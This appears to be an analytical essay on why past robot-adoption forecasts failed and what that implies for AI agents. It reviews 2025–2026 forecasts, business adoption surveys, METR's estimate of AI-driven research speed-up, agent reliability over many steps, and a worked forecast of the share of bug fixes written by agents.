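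Scarce expertise fits the shortage of integrators that European manufacturers complained about, but it doesn't explain Amazon's difficulties with picking.

Sankaran and Knepper also argue that most failed robot companies could build their technology but sold something people did not want. Bruce Welty, who founded the warehouse robot company Locus Robotics, made the same complaint about Baxter, telling Crowe it was "a roboticist's robot, not a tool for a job". ASME found that customers did not know what to do with Baxter's two arms.

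It is hard to tell whether Pepper failed for technical reasons or because customers didn't want it. The argument for technical failure is stronger for Baxter, since its customers could buy the arm they wanted from Universal Robots.

### Forgotten successes

Famous failures may mislead, because people remember them and forget forecasts that came true. Jeff Burnstein, who has worked for the robot industry's trade association since 1983, recalled in IndustryWeek's *That Was Then* (2017) that stories about failure followed when GM cancelled a few significant orders. Robots kept selling afterwards but got much less attention.

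The American forecasts for 1990 best answer the objection that the failed forecasts were chosen in hindsight. Hunt and Hunt gathered them in 1983, before anyone knew which would fail, and every one was too high. They left out several private market studies because they had not seen the originals, but noted that those studies projected 100,000 robots or more, so including them would only have added to the failures. However, all these forecasters were watching the same boom, so their errors were not independent.

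IFR's projections have missed in both directions, which supports the objection. *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* reports that the forecasters cut their projections sharply from the year before, mainly because they expected Asian markets to stagnate. They still expected worldwide sales of 97,000 robots in 2002. Sales in 2001 were only about 78,000, so reaching that figure would have required growth of about a quarter in one year.

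UNECE's *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe* projected growth of 7.5% a year, which implies about 104,000 sales in 2005. Asian countries alone bought more than 76,000 robots that year, so the rest of the world needed to buy only about 28,000 for sales to reach the projection. The projection was almost certainly too low, since North American orders also set a record in 2005.

IFR's projections of the number of robots in use look more accurate than its sales forecasts, partly because the projections and the later counts both assume that robots last 12 years. An error in that assumption largely cancels out when the two are compared, even though it greatly affects the total. UNECE estimated that 757,000 robots were in use at the end of 2001 if robots last 12 years, and 1,020,000 if they last 15.

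Brooks's predictions are a weaker control because a long delay could not prove most of them wrong. The car executives whose missed dates he collected may also have been bolder than most forecasters, since their promises made news.

Neither record includes many ordinary long-range forecasts of new uses for robots. IFR looked three or four years ahead at machines factories were already buying, while most of the forecasts that failed badly predicted that robots would do new jobs or win new kinds of customers. The cases are good evidence of how such forecasts go wrong, but not of how often.

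## AI agents: which lessons carry over

An AI agent is a program that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. A coding agent, for example, can read a bug report, find the fault in a company's code, change the code and test the result. Since 2025 most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve, the opposite of the usual error with robots. Forecasts of how agents would affect companies and jobs have been more like the robot forecasts, and some only partly came true.

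### Forecasts made in 2025

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. In March Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists both as misses, along with Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

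Altman was about half right. Some companies did put agents to work in 2025, but few saw much change in their output. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Amodei's forecast is harder to score because he did not say whose code he meant, and the share at Anthropic could be very different from the share worldwide.

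Other forecasts from the same period were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd found that events they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

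The first five rows below come from Todd. The sixth comes from a McKinsey survey described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). The last comes from the US Census Bureau's business survey, as reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time | End of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
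| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks | End of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| The *AI 2027* scenario | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year | September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | End of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
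| Companies in McKinsey's survey | 32% expect AI to reduce their workforce within a year | 2026 | About half that share reported a reduction |
| US businesses | About 22.7% use AI | Late 2026 | 25.0% |

The revenue figures are annualised, meaning that they project a recent period's sales over a full year.

Todd's forecasts mostly concern test scores and sales, which show that AI is improving and that customers will pay for it, but not how much work agents finish without help. He also chose which forecasts to score, although he included his own bad ones. In McKinsey's survey, by contrast, twice as many companies expected job cuts as later reported them.

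Todd explains that many of his early forecasts were too low because he put them halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster trend after it. AI continued on the faster trend. For American robots in 1985, the same compromise would have been much more accurate than Tani's equation, which extended the boom. Neither case gives a general rule about whether a recent acceleration will last.

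*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of AI development that many readers thought far-fetched. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that its measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At those rates, an event predicted for 24 months after publication would arrive 8 to 13 months late, a smaller error than in all but a few of the robot forecasts.

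### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo work at the AI Futures Project, which updates its forecasts every few months. Musk's date for selling robots to other companies has kept moving later, but the project's dates moved earlier three times in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

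The group changed its forecasts only slightly in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added revenue and the speed-up in coding to the evidence. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI researchers so capable that a company would prefer them to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

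Their main new evidence concerns Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) explains that METR combined many test results into one score, which rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026:

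speed-up due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Such a surprise is a good reason to change the forecast, but also a reason to doubt the model. The group also used several simpler methods, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

The evidence is limited to a single company over about a year, METR calls the 80% share a guess, and METR removed from its public report the evidence that growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration. With other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Extending a rate measured during rapid growth was also Tani's mistake. But unlike robots, AI is already helping engineers develop its successors, so growth could speed up further.

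AI companies are more like Amazon, which controlled both its robots and its warehouses, than like robot makers. They make the agents, employ the engineers who use them, and can change their own procedures quickly. Agents could therefore take over research there years before they take over accounting at an ordinary manufacturer. Even the forecast about white-collar work covers only what AI will be able to do, not how many employers will have let it do that work.

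The group also assumes that no company or government deliberately slows AI development, which may already be wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. OpenAI has also called for a slower pace but gave no details. If no such AI exists at the end of 2027, the group and its critics could disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or whether a deliberate slowdown meant it no longer applied.

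### Who uses AI, and who uses agents

Most official surveys cover AI use of any kind, including an employee occasionally asking a chatbot to improve an email. McKinsey's survey is one of the few with separate figures for agents.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| US businesses that use AI (Census Bureau, late 2026) | 25.0% |
| US employees who use AI at work a few times a year or more (Gallup, August 2026) | 53% |
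| US employees who use AI at work every day (Gallup, August 2026) | 16% |
| Large companies scaling up agents (McKinsey, August 2026) | 40% |
| Smaller companies scaling up agents (McKinsey, August 2026) | 22% |
| All companies scaling up coding agents (McKinsey, August 2026) | About 20% |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit (McKinsey, August 2026) | 37% |

The share of large companies scaling up agents was 27% and rose over the next year, while the share of smaller companies did not change. McKinsey defines large companies as those with more than $1 billion in revenue. Large companies are also ahead with robots, though agents, unlike robots, need no floor space or safety cages.

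McKinsey's agent figures are probably too high for companies in general. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, broke down the Census data by company size and found that 40.7% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI of any kind. If that is right, 40% of large companies can hardly be scaling up agents, unless companies with revenue over $1 billion are much further ahead than those with a few hundred employees. People who answer a survey on AI may also be keener on it than those who don't, and they can interpret "scaling" however they like.

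Surveys of AI use differ as widely as counts of humanoid robots. Federal Reserve (2026) compared estimates from late 2025 and found 18% in the Census survey but 78% in a survey of executives, which gives more weight to firms with more employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, weighted the Census data in the same way and got 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for about 14 of the 60 points, and the rest must come mainly from the questions and the companies that answered. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. That figure appears to cover customers of Ramp, a business payment card provider whose clients are probably unusually modern.

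The growth in AI use is clearer than its current level. According to the Census Bureau, the share of US businesses using AI rose from 18% around the end of 2025 to 25% about 11 months later. At that pace, half would use it in early 2030. Far fewer companies use robots, but using AI is a much lower bar because trying a chatbot costs almost nothing.

Short-term changes in these surveys can mislead forecasters. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of Census data and reported that AI adoption was trending down at large companies. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November, so the figures before and after are not comparable. In the new series, use has risen steadily among companies of every size class since February 2026.

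AI's effects on jobs remain small. In a Census supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said it had raised it and 2.0% said it had lowered it. The answers had been much the same two years earlier (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count misses jobs companies never filled, and it may include some they would have cut anyway. The bank still expects a wave of AI layoffs but now calls it delayed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

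The benefits are also uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. Another 9% said it saved them eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of the hours saved. An average across all workers is therefore a poor measure of AI's effect in the jobs where it matters most.

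### Ability and cost

Limited technical capability delayed more of the robot projects than any other cause, and it is shrinking fastest as an obstacle for agents. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was 2054. Todd reports that AI did so in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. He had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

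Unlike robot makers, AI developers can test a new version on thousands of tasks in a day without breaking anything. They can also release an improved model to every customer at once, whereas a better gripper has to be built and fitted to each robot.

Agents are also cheap to copy. Foxconn's plan needed more robots than anyone could supply, but a company that wants 1,000 more agents needs only the computing power to run them.

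The computing power that agents use comes from very expensive data centres. Goldman Sachs put AI-related investment by companies worldwide at over $1 trillion for 2026, about 60 times IFR's estimate of annual factory spending on industrial robots. In McKinsey's survey, about a fifth of respondents said operating costs, including fees for running AI models, had limited their use of AI. Data centres, like automated car plants, have to run near full capacity to earn a return. A fall in demand could therefore slow the deployment of agents, as it did with robots after 1985, though the 2026 figures show no sign of this.

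### Reliability over many steps

Agents work in sequences, and a mistake early on can spoil everything after it. If each step succeeds with the same probability and any error ruins the task, then:

chance of finishing correctly = (success rate per step)^(number of steps)

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 50-step task only about 61% of the time, since 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61. To complete 95% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

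The picture improves a great deal if the agent catches and repairs its own mistakes. If it repairs a share *r* of them, the error rate that matters falls to:

remaining error rate = (1 − success rate per step) × (1 − *r*)

| Success per step | Steps | No repairs | Half of errors repaired | 90% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 8% | 28% | 78% |
| 99% | 50 | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 99% | 200 | 13% | 37% | 82% |
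| 99.9% | 50 | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |

In a 50-step task, repairing 90% of errors has the same effect as raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%. An agent can repair only errors that it can detect. Code that fails a test produces an error message, so the agent knows it has to try again, but a report with a wrong figure looks the same as a correct one.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it doesn't account for the many errors that are harmless. But it also omits errors that share a cause, such as an instruction the agent misread at the start. In that case the agent will probably misjudge its own work when it checks it, and the repair rate will be lower than its developers expect.

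METR measures reliability with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI system completes at a chosen success rate. The 80% horizon passed three hours in April 2026, and Todd's forecast of about six hours by the end of the year seemed on track in October. But an agent that fails one task in five is far less reliable than most employers would accept without checking its work.

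A rough calculation shows how much shorter the tasks would have to be for higher reliability. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour of work, then:

horizon at 99% = horizon at 80% × ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.80) ≈ horizon at 80% ÷ 22

If failures were spread evenly over time, a six-hour horizon at an 80% success rate would shrink to about 16 minutes at 99%. Real failures are unlikely to be so evenly spread, and some long tasks are much easier than others. Still, this calculation may help explain why the same system can impress people who test it on hard problems and frustrate those who want it to handle routine ones unsupervised.

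### Fitting agents into a company

Integration was often the largest part of a robot's cost, and agents need it too. An agent needs access to a company's files and systems, which may be out of date, incomplete or scattered across programs that do not exchange data. Someone has to check the agent's work and decide what it may change without approval. The company remains responsible if the result harms a customer.

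Suppose an AI agent saves $5 of labour on each supplier invoice it pays, and each wrong payment costs $500 to fix. Even if the agent is free to run, it saves money only if it gets fewer than 1% of payments wrong. A person could approve each payment, but if each approval costs $4, only $1 of the saving is left. A cheaper or more capable model would not change this much unless the company trusted it enough to check fewer payments.

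Companies have so far done little of this work. According to Gallup, 49% of American employees say their organisation has adopted AI tools, but only 26% say it has communicated a clear plan for using them. In organisations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees say it has made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done.

McKinsey's figures fit the same pattern. Eight in ten respondents say AI has made them more productive, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit has stayed at about 37%. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the companies gaining most from AI, those of about 6% of respondents, redesign their work around it instead of adding it to existing procedures. The same approach worked at NUMMI. But well-run companies may be better both at redesigning work and at making money, so the survey cannot show that the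 redesign caused the gains.

Agents have one advantage over robots here, because they can do some of the integration themselves. A coding agent can write the program that connects it to a company's database, whereas a robot arm cannot design its own gripper. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. A person still has to give the agent permission to use the database and be accountable for what it does there.

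### Software as the welding of AI agents

Car makers bought robots mostly for welding, a job that suited robots unusually well. Software development is a similarly good fit for AI agents. The work is already digital, so an agent needs no hands or sensors. Automatic tests catch many of its errors, and programmers can undo a bad change in seconds. Many of the first customers also work in the same industry as the agents' developers and can judge the results.

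AI use is correspondingly high in the technology sector. More than 60% of computing and publishing businesses use AI, according to the Census figures. Gallup found that 44% of technology workers use it daily, compared with 8% to 17% of workers in most other industries. People who use AI for coding and automation report the largest productivity gains (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*).

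Robotics forecasters treated welding as typical and assumed that assembly would follow. Forecasts for AI agents could repeat this mistake by treating software as typical. Agents could hit a similar limit when they move from code to jobs where errors are hard to detect, such as negotiating a contract or managing a patient's care.

The comparison with robotics fails in one respect, because better welding robots did little to make assembly robots possible, while better software helps every other use of agents, including the tests that would catch their mistakes. An industry that could write a reliable automatic check for invoices or insurance claims would give its agents some of the advantages that coding agents have. Some work will be hard to check this way because people disagree about what a good result is.

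### How fast will agents spread?

The main disagreement is over how long most employers will take to adopt an agent once it can do a job. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it will take decades. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products built on them, and the slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. Better test scores mean faster progress only in the first. Their best-known precedent is the electric motor, which brought large productivity gains only after factory owners had spent decades redesigning their buildings and methods.

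Rodney Brooks reaches a similar conclusion from his time scales, which allow at least 20 years for software to be deployed widely. A forecast about radiologists supports them both. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them at reading scans within five years. AI Forecast Ledger lists the prediction as a miss. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and a hospital needs someone to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

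Todd and the AI Futures Project expect faster change. They point out that customers already spend more on AI than most forecasts predicted, so some customers clearly find it useful. Developers release better models every few months, far faster than a factory can replace its machines. And if AI is speeding up its own development, the agents available when a slow company finally adopts them will be much more capable than those it first considered.

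Opinion has moved towards the faster view since METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many people remain sceptical. Someone could expect AI's abilities to advance this quickly and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how long companies will take to use it.

The usage surveys cannot yet settle the dispute, because both sides expected roughly these results for 2026. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Yotzov and colleagues also asked executives about the previous three years, and for most of that time agents were much weaker than they are now. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. That would be slow by the AI Futures Project's standards,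 but American businesses have already adopted AI faster than they expected.

The slow view is right only if agents keep improving for several years while company profits, hours worked and output per employee barely change. If the use of coding agents levelled off well before most software teams had them, that would be especially good evidence for the slow view, because software teams have the best conditions for adopting agents. The history of electricity is weaker evidence, because agents, unlike factory motors, can be downloaded.

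For the fast view to be right, gains would have to appear in company accounts and national output figures, not just in people's reports of their own productivity. Use would also have to grow quickly in work with no automatic tests. Its supporters also need METR to publish the evidence it removed and someone to find a similar acceleration at a second company. High revenue alone is not enough, because companies also spent heavily on industrial robots during the boom that ended in 1985.

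### A worked forecast for bug fixing

One checkable forecasting question about agent work is what share of routine bug fixes agents will write in December 2027 at companies with revenue over $1 billion, with people only reviewing the fixes. A routine bug here is one that takes an engineer about three hours to fix.

share written by agents = ability × reliability × adoption

Ability is the share of bugs that an agent can attempt. The central estimate is 90% rather than 100% because some bugs appear only on a customer's equipment or need a manager to decide what the program should do.

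Reliability is the share of attempts that produce a fix good enough to pass review. If the 80% time horizon reaches six hours and the risk of failure per hour is constant, an agent should succeed on about 89% of three-hour tasks, since 0.8^(3/6) ≈ 0.89. Agents will probably do better than that by December 2027, but real bug reports are vaguer than test questions, so 90% is a reasonable guess for reliability.

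The cost of checking decides whether companies gain anything:

saving per bug = reliability × cost of fixing by hand − computing − checking

Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour, fixing a bug by hand costs $300, and computing costs $10 per attempt (all illustrative). If the agent succeeds 90% of the time and a person needs 30 minutes to check each fix, the agent saves 0.9 × $300 − $10 − $50 = $210 per bug. If checking takes two hours, the saving falls to $60, and at 2.6 hours it disappears. Halving the price of computing would add only $5 to the saving.

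Adoption is the share of suitable bugs that companies hand to agents. In McKinsey's survey, 31% of large companies were scaling up coding agents in August 2026. The share scaling up agents of any kind had risen 13 points in a year, and the same rate of increase would bring the share for coding agents to about 48% by the end of 2027. Companies will keep some bugs for people even then, so the central estimate for adoption is 40%.

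| Case | Ability | Reliability | Checking time | Saving per bug | Adoption | Share written by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 90% | 90% | 30 minutes | $210 | 40% | 32% |
| Weaker agent | 90% | 70% | 30 minutes | $150 | 40% | 25% |
| Perfect agent | 100% | 100% | 30 minutes | $240 | 40% | 40% |
| Slow checking discourages companies | 90% | 90% | 2 hours | $60 | 25% | 20% |
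| Rapid adoption | 90% | 90% | 30 minutes | $210 | 70% | 57% |

A perfect agent raises the answer by only eight points if adoption stays the same, while rapid adoption of an imperfect agent raises it by 25. The AI Futures Project could fairly object that the estimates are not independent, because a perfect agent would need less checking and could do much of its own integration, so more companies would use it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that companies will take years to trust it enough to stop checking.

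The saving also depends on how many faults reviewers miss. If agents introduce one extra serious fault for every 50 bugs they fix, and each fault costs $5,000 to repair, the average saving per bug falls by $100. Tests and reviewers would have to catch almost all serious faults before companies in banking or medicine handed over much of their code to agents.

Companies could check this forecast in early 2028 from their version-control systems, which record every change to a program, if they label the changes agents wrote. A share between 20% and 57% would fit one of the cases above. A share below 20% would mean that agents were spreading more slowly than the recent trend, even in the work best suited to them, and a share above 57% would mean that companies had adopted agents much faster than McKinsey's figures suggest.
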